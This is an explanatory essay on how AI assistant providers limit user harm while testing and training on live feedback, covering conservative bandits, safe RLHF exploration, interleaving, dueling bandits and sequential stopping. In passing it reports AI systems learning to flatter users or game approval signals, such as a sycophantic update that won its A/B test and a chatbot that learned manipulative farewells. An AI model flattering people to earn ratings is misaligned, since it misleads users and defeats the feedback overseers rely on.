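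Whether an assistant can learn without deliberate exploration depends on how well ratings of one kind of answer predict ratings of another. Assistants normally learn through a reward model, which helps. When Asghari and colleagues updated their language model directly from preferences instead, they got much weaker results. But a reward model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than a linear formula, so its predictions may be reliable for answers like those it was trained on and poor for unfamiliar ones. If so, an assistant is closer to the case in which a rating helps predict only the ratings of similar answers, where the greedy policy usually fails.

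Frequent retraining should limit how long a mistake lasts, but only if the assistant still produces the answers that would correct it. Raghavan and colleagues' proof still holds when the greedy policy learns in small batches instead of after every user, so the delay between updates to a live model, such as Cursor's, is not an obstacle in itself. Asghari and colleagues tested one method that collected 25,600 comparisons between updates, and they note that shorter gaps are known to improve results. However, earlier methods that updated after every small batch improved for a while and then collapsed.

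Retraining also doesn't bring back an answer that has become better since the policy dropped it. A company that relies on a greedy policy would have to retry abandoned options as users' expectations change, which is deliberate exploration.

A check like the one in Greedy-First could show where deliberate exploration is necessary. Because a company can't check every possible answer, it could sort answers into a few styles, describe each question by a list of features, and check whether each style still gets enough different kinds of question. Bastani and colleagues advise an initial period much longer than the number of arms (here, styles) times the number of features. For ten styles and 1,000 features, this means well over 10,000 rated answers, which a large provider could collect quickly. The company could then limit deliberate exploration to the styles that fail the check. But it would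 have to choose the styles and features well, because a check on broad categories can miss a small group of users whose questions look ordinary.

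## Keeping losses within a limit: conservative and safe bandits

A company that has to explore deliberately can still decide in advance how much it is prepared to lose. A conservative bandit checks that limit before every answer. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to improve its website with a bandit. Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations, so it can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. An ordinary bandit might break that limit in its first days, when it explores most. The rule was designed to protect a company's income, but with thumbs-ups in place of revenue, it limits the total loss to an assistant's users.

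### The constraint and Conservative UCB

Let μ₀ be the default's average reward and α the fraction of it that the company is willing to lose. If a_s is the arm that user s got, then after every user t the algorithm must satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

The left side is the total expected reward so far, and the right side is the total the default would have earned, reduced by the fraction α. Each default answer adds μ₀ to the left side but only (1 − α)μ₀ to the right, so it increases the margin available for exploration by αμ₀.

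Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the arm with the highest plausible average as its candidate, like any upper-confidence-bound rule. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward if it serves that candidate. The estimate counts the candidate, and every earlier answer from a variant, at the lowest plausible average for its arm, or at zero if that average is negative. It counts default answers at μ₀, which the company knows from long experience. If the pessimistic total meets the constraint, the user gets the candidate. Otherwise the user gets the default, which adds to the margin. As long as the plausible ranges contain the true averages, the constraint holds at every moment.

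Suppose the default has a reward of 0.70 per answer and α is 5%. The algorithm must average at least 0.665 per answer, so each default answer adds 0.035 to the margin. An untried variant might have a reward of zero, and one answer from it would then use up 0.665 of the margin. The algorithm therefore serves the default to the first 19 users and can try the variant on the twentieth.

After the default has served 10,000 answers, the margin is 350. That allows about 526 exploratory answers if each might be worth nothing. If the company knows that each is worth at least 0.60, each uses at most 0.065 of the margin, which then allows about 5,380. A variant worth at least 0.665 uses none of the margin, so the algorithm can serve it without limit.

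The algorithm moves between these cases as ratings arrive. In its simplest version, the plausible range extends √(2 ln(Kn³/δ)/n) on either side of the measured average, where K is the number of variants, n is the number of times this variant has been shown, and δ is the accepted chance that some range is wrong. Suppose there is one variant, δ is 5%, and 60% of the first 526 users liked it. The lowest plausible average is then about 0.31. The algorithm now counts each of the 526 answers as 0.31 instead of zero, which adds about 164 of the 350 back to the margin.

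If the algorithm had to keep assuming that exploratory answers were worthless, it could give them to only 5% of users. An A/B test that sends a fixed 5% of users to a variant therefore meets the same limit on average, whatever the variant is worth. Conservative UCB has an advantage over this test because it can explore on more than 5% of users when the evidence allows.

The margin depends on when the company starts counting. A company that has already served a billion default answers could claim a margin of 35 million, enough for more than 52 million worthless answers in a row. A limit on the running total therefore does little to protect users of a long-established assistant unless the company resets the count from time to time.

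### What the constraint costs

Serving the default to build up the margin adds to regret only if a variant is better. Suppose 80% of users would like the variant and its measured average stays at 80%. With α at 5% and no earlier answers to count, Conservative UCB serves the default about 2,400 times before it can keep serving the variant without building up more margin, which loses about 240 thumbs-ups. With α at 1%, the loss is about 1,620. Neither figure depends on how many users arrive later.

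Wu and colleagues prove that for T users the regret is at most of the order of

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of T. Ordinary UCB has the first term too, so the second is the price of the constraint. A cruder method, which they call BudgetFirst, serves only the default until the margin could cover the worst loss that ordinary UCB might make later. In the example, leaving out constants, that means about 68,000 default answers before the first exploratory one for a million users. Its worst-case regret is also the ordinary regret multiplied by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), instead of having a separate term added.

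They also prove a lower limit. For any algorithm that respects the constraint, there is some set of average rewards on which its regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 αμ₀) and √(KT/51.5).

With one variant, a million users and α at 5%, the first number is 0.6 and the second is 139. The first is larger only when α is below about 0.02%. This suggests that at the scale of a popular assistant, a 5% limit by itself need not add much to the loss, and that most of the 240 lost thumbs-ups come from the width of the algorithm's plausible ranges. Those ranges, like UCB1's, allow for very noisy rewards. Because a thumbs-up is always 0 or 1, ranges half as wide are still valid, and halving them cuts the loss from 240 to about 50.

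The lower limit applies even to an algorithm that only has to meet the constraint after the last user. In simulations, however, such an algorithm had less regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early.

### Defaults that depend on the question

An assistant's default doesn't earn the same reward on every question. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) lets the default vary with the context and uses the linear reward formula. Its algorithm, CLUCB, works like Conservative UCB. Among all the sets of weights that fit the data so far, it finds the one that gives the lowest combined reward for its own past choices and the new candidate. It serves the candidate only if the total reward under those weights would still keep losses within the limit.

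CLUCB's regret is at most that of an ordinary linear UCB algorithm plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of users. It learns only from the users who got a candidate. Kazerouni and colleagues do this to keep the proof simple, and they note that even very good knowledge of the default's results may reveal the weights only for answers like the default's.

The margin is shared between all questions. An assistant could build it up on thousands of simple lookups, then use it up exploring on a few hundred people who ask for help with a legal dispute, and still meet the constraint throughout.

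Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that both algorithms were often too cautious. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint using the true averages. It had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while the real version, which has to estimate them, had much more. So in that simulation, too, loose estimates caused almost all of the extra regret.

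CLUCB2 changes CLUCB in two ways. First, it adds up the rewards that users actually gave and subtracts one allowance for luck, instead of working out the worst case from the weights. This allowance doesn't depend on the number of features d, whereas CLUCB's grows like √d, so with 100 features it could be roughly ten times smaller. Second, if the most promising variant fails the check, CLUCB2 serves the most promising variant that passes, instead of the default. The two regret bounds are of the same order, so the evidence for an improvement comes from the paper's experiments.

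Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the total only every few days. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and the company checks weekly. With a 5% limit, the algorithm could give as many as 3,500 worthless answers on the first day and still pass by serving the default for the rest of the week. If the limit applied at every moment, it could give no more than 500 on the first day. They show that less frequent checks bring the regret closer to that of an unconstrained algorithm, but people who use the assistant early in the week get worse answers as a result.

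### Limits on every single answer

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies a stricter rule, in which the expected reward of each choice must be at least (1 − α) times that of the default's choice in the same round. Good results with earlier users can't make up for a choice that falls below this limit. The paper's algorithms choose only among actions that meet the rule under every set of weights that fits the data. When there is no such action, or the data isn't varied enough, they use the default with a small random change so that they can keep learning. They need only about log T of these cautious rounds in T rounds, while the earlier method they improve on had a bound of about √T. For a million users, ignoring constants, that is about 14 rounds versus 1,000.

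The random change is easy to make when the action is a dose or an advertising budget, because the algorithm can adjust the amount by 5%. An assistant can't give someone 95% of one answer and 5% of another. It could give each user a 5% chance of getting the variant. If the default earns 0.70, this keeps every user's expected reward at 0.665 or more, but one user in 20 would still get the variant's answer in full.

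The constraint that Moradipari and colleagues use applies to a treatment's expected effect. A patient can do badly on a treatment that is good on average, so their claim that the constraint would prevent harm to any single patient in a clinical trial is too strong. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), which extends the rule to a group of cooperating learners, makes a similar claim about recommendations that users would strongly dislike. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the rule to several related problems at once and still assumes that the default's reward is known in every round.

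### Beyond linear formulas

User ratings of a language model's answers are unlikely to follow a linear formula. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) allows any reward function that a chosen prediction method, such as a neural network, can learn. It counts costs instead of rewards and requires the total cost to stay below (1 + α) times the default's. For a good default, this makes the same α a tighter limit than it would be with rewards. If 70% of users like the default, its average cost is 0.30, so an α of 5% allows an extra cost of 0.015 per answer. After 10,000 default answers, the margin is 150, compared with 350 when counting rewards.

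Their simpler algorithm predicts each arm's cost and usually picks the cheapest. It picks any other arm with probability

1/(K + γ × gap),

where K is the number of arms, gap is the difference in predicted cost and γ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the leader. With two arms and γ at 100, an arm that looks worse by 0.01 gets a third of the picks, and one that looks worse by 0.1 gets about 8%. Before serving the pick, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs, includes an allowance for prediction errors, and falls back on the default if the limit might break. It needs no plausible range for each prediction, which would be hard to obtain from a neural network.

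Deb and colleagues tested two such algorithms on six classification datasets. Each class was an arm, and choosing a wrong class gave a loss of 1. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had less regret than the linear method and stayed within the limit, while versions without the safety check exceeded it. The default in these tests always chose the same class, so it was right only as often as that class occurred. A working assistant would be a much harder default to improve on.

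The four kinds of limit treat the same inferior variant very differently. The table assumes the company knows that the variant averages 0.60 and the default 0.70, and that α is 5%.

| Limit | Share of users who can get the variant |
|---|---|
| Total reward at every moment (Wu and colleagues) | Up to 35% |
| Total reward at checkpoints (Garcelon and colleagues) | Up to 35% between two checkpoints, in any order |
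| Total cost at every moment (Deb and colleagues) | Up to 15% |
| Expected reward of every answer (Moradipari and colleagues) | None |

### A separate limit on harm

All these rules limit the loss of reward, so, like regret, they miss a variant that users like but that harms some of them. To stop showing such a variant, the algorithm needs a separate measure of harm and a threshold for it.

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, starting from one action the company already knows is safe. One version of its constraint limits the average cost over the algorithm's random choice of action. Suppose the threshold is 2 harms in 10,000, the default causes 1 and a variant causes 11. Giving the variant to 10% of users brings the average to exactly 2, so this version allows it, while a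 constraint on each action would rule it out.

A limit on harm can also permanently exclude the arm that users like best, which Moradipari and colleagues note makes learning more complicated. A limit on lost reward can only delay the use of that arm, because the best arm always earns at least as much as the default.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, object that a limit on expected cost still permits frequent bad outcomes. In their model the algorithm chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and a larger dose increases the benefit, the average cost and the unpredictability of both. They require the cost that actually occurs to stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. If g is the strength of the dose, c is the expected cost at full strength and κ is the size of the noise, it is enough that

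g × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose c is 0.4, κ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. A limit on expected cost allows the full dose because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if the noise is normally distributed, the actual cost will exceed 0.5 about 31% of the time. With δ at 1%, the new condition limits g to about 0.5. The true chance of exceeding the threshold is then about 0.1%, and the patient gets about half the benefit.

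In the experiments, costs exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds with this method and in 13% to 24% with a method that limited only the expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano had no suitable medical data, so they used artificial data and battery records, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost.

An assistant has no obvious equivalent of giving a patient a smaller dose. Limiting the expected harm is the same as limiting the probability of harm when harm either happens or doesn't. The two limits differ when harm varies in severity, as with the amount of money a user loses by following bad advice.

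### Safe exploration while training a language model

Training on live feedback has the same problem as choosing between finished systems, since users may get each intermediate version of the model. Developers often train for helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, but common methods guarantee at best that the final model respects the limit, or that the versions do so on average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version that produces answers during training to respect it, including the slightly altered copies used to find out which way to change the model.

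In each round, the method generates answers with the current model and asks people whether each one is acceptably harmless. It uses their replies to estimate the safety margin, which is how far the model's average harmlessness lies above the limit. It then makes copies of the model with small random changes. Each copy answers the same prompts as the original with the same random seed, so any difference between their answers comes from the change. People judge which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, and the method combines the changes that did well into an update.

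To stay within the limit, the method maximizes

helpfulness + η × log(safety margin),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin approaches zero. In an update, each gain in safety carries a weight of η divided by the margin. With η at 0.1, the weight is 0.2 when the margin is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.01, so close to the limit safety outweighs almost any gain in helpfulness. The method uses a pessimistic estimate of the margin, and it keeps each update small enough to use up no more than half of what is left. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version stays within the limit, provided that training starts from a model that is already safe.

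They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about three billion parameters. They froze the model and trained an add-on with only eight adjustable numbers. No people took part. Two existing seven-billion-parameter models, trained to score helpfulness and harm, supplied the underlying scores, and they simulated 256 noisy raters for each question.

| Training method | Versions over the harm limit | Worst safety margin | Final helpfulness score |
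|---|---|---|---|
| New method | None | +0.025 | 2.74, up from 2.39 |
| Earlier method with a limit that holds on average | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

A third run, which trained for helpfulness alone, drove the margin to about −0.9. The new method therefore met its safety guarantee over three repeated runs but lost some helpfulness. Part of the earlier method's helpfulness advantage came from unsafe versions, since its safe versions averaged 2.86.

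The number of judgments is the main obstacle to using this on a real assistant. With these settings, adjusting eight numbers over 300 rounds takes about 157 million rater judgments. One part of the theoretical requirement grows with the fifth power of the number of adjustable values, so training 80 values instead of eight would multiply that part by 100,000. The guarantee also covers only average harmlessness over all prompts, as raters judge it. Adjusting only eight numbers probably leaves a model little room to find answers that a scoring model wrongly rates as safe. A full training run leaves much more room, as the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions show.

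### What the limits would protect in an assistant

Every guarantee here assumes the default is acceptable. If the default flatters people, a limit based on approval makes it harder to replace with something less flattering. People rated Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot about 8% below the flattering one, so with the flattering one as the default and α at 5%, a conservative bandit would treat the critical one as the risky option and limit how often it is used. The limit would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update, which won its A/B test.

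Like regret, a limit on total losses does not account for how bad any single answer is, so an answer that causes a missed legal deadline counts no more against the limit than a dull joke.

A separate limit on rare harm would address this, but it leaves very little room to explore. Suppose the default seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 and the company allows 5% more harm than that in total. Each default answer then adds 0.000005 to the margin. If the company knows nothing about a variant, it must assume the first exposure could cause harm, so it needs about 200,000 default answers first. Later exposures need far fewer default answers each as evidence accumulates. When n exposures have produced no harm, a standard statistical limit on the true rate is 3/n, or about three harmed users over all n exposures. About 600,000 default answers would cover them, however large n becomes. Tests with paid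 raters or staff could supply some of that evidence before any user sees the variant.

But this calculation treats the absence of reported harm as evidence of safety, although some harms appear late or go unreported. If a variant's harms took a month to appear, it would look safe for that month, and the algorithm would send it more users. A company could count each exposure as safe only after harm has had time to appear, but this would delay learning by the same amount and wouldn't help with harms that nobody reports.

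Changes in what users ask or expect can also break the guarantee unnoticed. Suppose the company treats the default's reward as fixed at 0.70, but questions then become easier and the default would now earn 0.80. The requirement is still 0.665, so a variant earning 0.70 passes, although it is 12.5% worse than the default and the company meant to allow only 5%. Wu and colleagues give a version that lets the variants' rewards change arbitrarily, with a larger penalty, but it still assumes the default's reward is constant. The company could measure the default's current reward by keeping a random group of users on it.

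The evidence for these algorithms comes from proofs, simulations and stored data, and in Chen and colleagues' case from simulated raters. None of it documents a deployed assistant that uses a conservative or safe bandit, though a company could run one without announcing it. In their accounts of live testing, OpenAI, xAI, Cursor and Anthropic have described small test groups, gradual rollouts, monitoring and reversals. A staged rollout with a stopping limit is the closest practice to a conservative bandit, but it reacts only after complaints arrive, whereas the bandit accounts for the worst plausible loss before it serves an answer.

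## Comparing systems with fewer exposures: interleaving, duels and early stopping

Besides limiting how much users lose while it learns, a company can reduce the loss by learning the same thing from fewer users. Much of the noise in an A/B test comes from differences between people, since some users like almost everything and others like very little. If the same person reacts to both systems, those differences largely cancel out. Search engines do this with interleaving, which merges the results of two systems into one list and records which system's results people click.

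### Merging two ranked lists

Team-draft interleaving works like two captains picking players for a game. Suppose engine 1 ranks pages A, B, C and engine 2 ranks C, A, D. Engine 1 wins a coin toss and adds its top page, A, and engine 2 then adds C. Engine 2 wins the next toss. Its first two pages are already in the list, so it adds D, and engine 1 then adds B. The searcher sees A, C, D, B. If she clicks C and D, engine 2 wins this search by two clicks to none.

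Over thousands of searches, two equally good engines should each win about half of the searches that have a winner. If one engine wins clearly more than half, people prefer its results. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used this method on an academic search engine to compare every pair of five recommender systems.

Interleaving needs little data because the same people judge both systems on the same searches, and a choice between two options gives more information than a separate score for each (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*).

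### How much traffic it saves

An early large study, *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), used data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers. According to the literature cited in *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023), an A/B test needs 10 to 100 times more traffic than interleaving to tell which system is better. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, lists companies' own figures, from 10–50 times at Etsy to 100–500 times at DoorDash.

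Amazon measured a 60-fold gain from interleaving across ten experiments. Airbnb needs faster tests more than most companies, because its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, report a gain of about 50-fold. They also tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top of the page. The A/B test took weeks to show that this reduced bookings. Interleaving could detect it with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, which would spare users weeks of worse results.

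In one of Amazon's comparisons, interleaving used 1.15% as many samples as the A/B test. From the interleaving result, the team predicted that the new system would lower one metric by 0.32%, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The A/B test measured a 0.15% drop, with a margin of error that included zero.

At Airbnb, interleaving and A/B tests pointed in the same direction in 82% of 29 comparisons. Part of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because A/B results are noisy too. In Amazon's 75 comparisons, the two methods disagreed about as often as chance would predict.

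### When merged results mislead

Other disagreements come from the interleaving method itself. Balanced interleaving, an older method, tosses one coin to decide which engine goes first, then lets the engines take turns. It reached the wrong conclusion in three of Amazon's ten experiments. If two engines' rankings are the same except that one adds a new page near the top, every page below it drops a place in that ranking, so the other engine ranks those pages higher and gets the credit for them. Bi, Castells and colleagues give an example in which a user who clicks at random gives one engine three times as much credit as the other. They correct for this by dividing each engine's credit by its share of the places that can earn credit.

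Team-draft interleaving can also give the wrong result, as *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves. Suppose one engine ranks A, B, C, the other ranks B, C, A, and the searcher wants only C. Whatever the coin tosses, C comes third in the merged list, and each engine is equally likely to have added it. The result is a tie, although the second engine ranks C one place higher. Zhang and colleagues consider such errors negligible because small differences in position barely affect bookings.

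At Airbnb, interleaving wrongly predicted that a new ranker would cause a large fall in bookings. The ranker moved some listings up to serve a second goal while trying to keep bookings steady. In the A/B test, people who saw only its list booked as often as before. But people who saw the merged list preferred the old ranker's listings, which looked more attractive by comparison. A short chat answer might likewise satisfy a reader on its own but look thin beside a long one.

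Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing both lists and showing only one. They then check where the other ranker would have placed the listing the user booked. This method needed about one-fifteenth of the traffic of an A/B test on their main metric, and its results correlated with A/B test results at 0.65, compared with 0.6 for interleaving.

### Dueling bandits

A dueling bandit is an algorithm that chooses which two options, or arms, to compare next. In each round it shows a user both arms and learns only which one the user prefers. It aims to find the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm in more than half of their duels.

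There may be no arm that beats every other. Suppose a third of users rank brief answers first, then detailed, then friendly. Another third rank detailed first, then friendly, then brief, and the rest rank friendly first, then brief, then detailed. Then brief beats detailed, detailed beats friendly and friendly beats brief, each by two to one. Bi, Li and colleagues looked for such cycles among ten of Amazon's ranking systems and found none, but users may differ more about how an assistant should talk to them than about rankings.

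Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, distinguish two kinds of regret. Strong regret adds 1 for every duel unless both arms are the Condorcet winner. Weak regret adds 1 only if the Condorcet winner is missing from the pair. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses the same definitions. Suppose that in 1,000 duels the Condorcet winner is missing from 50, appears with a weaker arm in 450 and fills both places in 500. The strong regret is 500 and the weak regret is 50.

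Weak regret suits a user who needs only one good option on the screen, such as someone choosing a restaurant from a list of suggestions. Once the best arm is always in the pair, weak regret stops growing, so the algorithm can keep testing that arm against different challengers. Strong regret increases each time a challenger is shown, and in the worst case no algorithm can stop it from growing at least logarithmically with the number of users.

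### Winner Stays, step by step

Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, gives each arm, such as a brief, detailed or friendly style, a score equal to its wins minus its losses. Each duel compares the two arms with the highest scores. When scores are tied, the algorithm prefers arms from the previous duel.

1. All scores start at 0. The algorithm picks two styles at random, brief and friendly, and the user prefers brief. Brief now has 1, friendly has −1 and detailed still has 0.
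2. Brief and detailed have the highest scores, so they meet next. Detailed wins twice in a row, which leaves it with 2 and brief with −1. Every style has now played, so the first round ends.
3. Detailed starts the second round as champion against a challenger with a score of −1. The challenger drops out once it has lost one more duel than it has won. Detailed drops out only if it falls four duels behind.
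4. The champion's lead grows in every round. In the third round, detailed has to fall seven duels behind its first challenger, and in the fourth round ten.

The chance that the first challenger replaces the detailed arm is about 7.6% in the second round, 2.0% in the third and 0.6% in the fourth. This chance shrinks so quickly that the total expected weak regret stays below a fixed number, however many users arrive. With three arms, Chen and Frazier's bound is 750 duels if the better arm in every pair wins at least 60% of the time. If it wins only 51% of the time, the bound is about 581,000 duels, so the guarantee is little use when the arms are nearly equal.

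A second version of the algorithm, for strong regret, alternates these duels with increasingly long periods in which it shows only the current winner. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of users, which *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) lists as the best possible rate.

Amazon's team found dueling bandits hard to use because the company would have to move traffic automatically between many rounds of tests without earlier rounds affecting later ones, and because regret is hard to express in business terms. Instead, the team interleaved all 45 pairs of its ten ranking systems at once. It estimated that A/B tests would have needed more than three times the time and 2.5 times the traffic.

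### Side-by-side answers in an assistant

A provider can't merge two chat answers as it would two lists of links, because half of one explanation followed by half of another would make no sense. It can instead show both answers in full, as ChatGPT does when it asks users which of two they prefer. Copilot Arena, a research tool for programmers, shows completions from two models in a code editor, one above the other, and the programmer accepts one with a keystroke. Public arenas such as LM Arena also show users answers from two unnamed models to compare.

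The main benefit of a duel for the user is getting the default's answer as well. In an A/B test, Tom saw only the friendly answer that left out the deadline for claiming his deposit. If he had seen both answers, he might still have voted for the friendly one, but he could have read about the deadline. Weak regret assumes this protection, which fails if he reads only the first answer or follows the worse one.

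The saving in exposures depends on whether users can say that they have no preference. Suppose 70% of users would approve of the default and 69% of the variant. Of all users, 2.5% would approve of only the default, 1.5% would approve of only the variant, and the rest would react to both in the same way. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, an A/B test needs 67,200 users to detect the difference. If each user sees both answers, the same rule requires 8 × s/d² users, where s is the share who state a preference and d is the difference in approval rates.

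| Method | Users needed | Extra answers to read |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 67,200 | none |
| Two answers, users can say "no difference" | about 3,200 | about 3,200 |
| Two answers, users must choose | about 80,000 | about 80,000 |

If everyone has to choose, the 96% who have no preference pick at random, and their votes obscure the preferences of the other 4%. If an extra answer takes half a minute to read, users spend about 27 hours in total on the extra answers when there is a "no difference" button, and about 670 hours when they have to choose. Short code completions are much quicker to compare than long chat answers, so the method is better suited to code editors.

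The choices can also be biased. Indifferent readers may pick whichever answer comes first, so providers need to randomize the order. A programmer may accept the first completion that appears before seeing the other, so the tool has to show both at once, which makes the programmer wait for the slower model. Randomizing the order can't correct a shared preference for flattery, like the one Cheng and colleagues measured.

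The people who answer are not a random sample of users either. Suppose 30% of users respond to the prompt and 60% of them choose the variant, while only 45% of those who skip it would have chosen it. The variant wins the vote, but only 49.5% of all users prefer it. Arena visitors are a more extreme case, since they come to compare models and may ask questions they would never ask at work. Programmers in Copilot Arena, by contrast, have to work with the code they accept.

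A provider can instead alternate systems between turns, so that each user rates both and reads nothing extra. But the second system sees the first one's answer and may copy its style or build on its mistake. A bad first answer can also lower the user's rating of the next one. Airbnb had a similar problem when two rankers shared data on the same user's recent behaviour, because the better ranker benefited from clicks on the weaker one's results. Switching systems only between conversations reduces these effects but leaves fewer comparisons per user.

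Airbnb's approach of computing both results and showing one could also work for an assistant. Suppose a variant's answer differs in substance from the default's on only 10% of questions, and those questions account for the whole one-point gap in approval. The gap on those questions is then ten points, which a test can detect with 336 users per arm. The company would need about 6,700 users to find those 672, a tenth of what the ordinary test requires. It would have to pay for two answers to every question and find a reliable way to tell a real difference from a rewording.

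### Choosing which answers to compare

Since every comparison takes a user's time, a company should ask about the pairs of answers from which it would learn most. Asghari and colleagues cut the necessary feedback tenfold with an algorithm that looks for such pairs. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model includes 100 small networks that start from different random weights, and each predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the other. The algorithm asks about the pair on which these predictions vary most.

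If all 100 networks predict that a rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers, the rater's choice is no evidence against any of them. For another pair, half of the networks might give the first answer a 90% chance of being chosen and the other half 10%. The average prediction is still 50%, but a single choice is now strong evidence against half of the networks, so the algorithm selects this pair for rating.

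In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral", one of which is probably wrong. The rule for picking pairs doesn't depend on how good the answers are, so on a live product it could show some users a worse answer because the reward model is unsure about it.

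Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow with more feedback. They predict that one million choices would match a billion conventional ones, but they base this prediction on extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters. It scored both answers, and a random draw weighted by the scores picked the winner. This simulated rater never skips a question, gets tired or favours the first answer. It also judged the finished models, so the tenfold gain shows how quickly the algorithm learned one simulated rater's preferences. The gain could well be smaller with human raters.

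A live version would also take about three to four weeks at Cursor's pace of 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and gather data. At one update per 64 choices, the experiment's 20,000 or so choices would mean about 310 updates. A large assistant could collect 64 choices in seconds, but each update would still have to go through that cycle.

### Past behaviour and early stopping

Ordinary A/B tests can also manage with fewer users. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies widely use data from before an experiment to reduce noise. If a user approved of nearly every answer last month, a thumbs-up this month says little about the variant. The company therefore subtracts the part of each user's result that their history predicts:

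adjusted result = Y − θ(X − average X),

where Y is the user's result during the test, X is the same measure beforehand and θ is the slope that best predicts Y from X. The variant can't have affected X, and random assignment gives both groups similar histories, so the adjustment doesn't favour either system. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, the one-point test needs about 17,100 users per arm instead of 33,600, and the expected loss from a worse variant falls from 336 thumbs-ups to 171. At 0.3 it still needs about 30,600. New users have no history, and most people rate answers so rarely that an assistant may be closer to the lower figure. Past behaviour also does little to predict rare harms.

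Stopping a bad test early would reduce exposures further, but it is easy to do wrongly. A team that checks its results every day and stops at the first significant difference is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. With 20 evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, a test of two identical systems produces a false alarm about 25% of the time.

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every user and still limit the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a company knows from long experience that its default seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and it wants to catch a variant that harms 2 in 10,000. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each exposure, multiplies the score by the probability of what happened at the higher rate, divided by the probability at the lower rate. A harm doubles the score, and an exposure without harm multiplies it by about 0.9999. If the variant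 is as safe as the default, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore stop the test at 20 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the variant harms 2 users in 10,000, the sequential test stops after about 84,000 exposures on average, by which time the variant has harmed about 17 people. The fixed test described earlier exposes 240,000 people to the variant, which harms 48 of them, though part of the reduction comes from already knowing the default's rate. If the variant harms 10 in 10,000, the sequential test stops after five or six people are harmed, while the fixed test continues until the variant has harmed about 240.

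Even so, four harms bring the score to at most 16, so this test can never stop before the fifth. A company that would end the test over one such harm has to make that decision separately from the statistical stopping rule.

Stopping early because a variant looks good is riskier. A test that stops at a high point tends to overstate the gain, and it leaves less time for slow harms to appear. OpenAI's April 2025 update won its A/B test, so it might have reached all users sooner under a rule that ended tests early on good results. A company can avoid these risks by using the sequential rule only to withdraw variants and requiring every other test to run its full length.

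## Who bears the cost of exploration

A company that stops a bad test early reduces the total loss, but what remains still falls on particular people. Group regret measures how much of it falls on one group, such as the users of a free plan:

R_T^g = Σ [μ(a*_t) − μ(a_t)], summed over those of the T users who belong to group g.

As in ordinary regret, a_t is the arm that user t got, but a*_t is now the best arm available to that user. The two groups in a test may have different options, since a company may reserve its largest model for subscribers. The group regrets sum to the ordinary regret.

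### Why the cheapest test falls on the worse-served group

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example with two groups and three arms. Group A can get arms 1 and 2, and group B can get arms 1 and 3. Suppose group A is an assistant's free users, whose usual model (arm 2) has a 60% approval rate, and group B is its subscribers, whose usual model (arm 3) has an 80% rate. Arm 1 is a new model that only 50% of users would approve of, but the company doesn't know this and needs 1,000 trials to establish that it is worse than the free users' usual model.

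Each trial reduces the number of thumbs-ups by an average of 0.1 for a free user and 0.3 for a subscriber. Running all 1,000 trials on free users therefore loses 100 thumbs-ups, while splitting them evenly between the two groups loses 200 (50 from free users and 150 from subscribers). A company that wants the smallest total loss will run every trial on free users, who already have the worse model.

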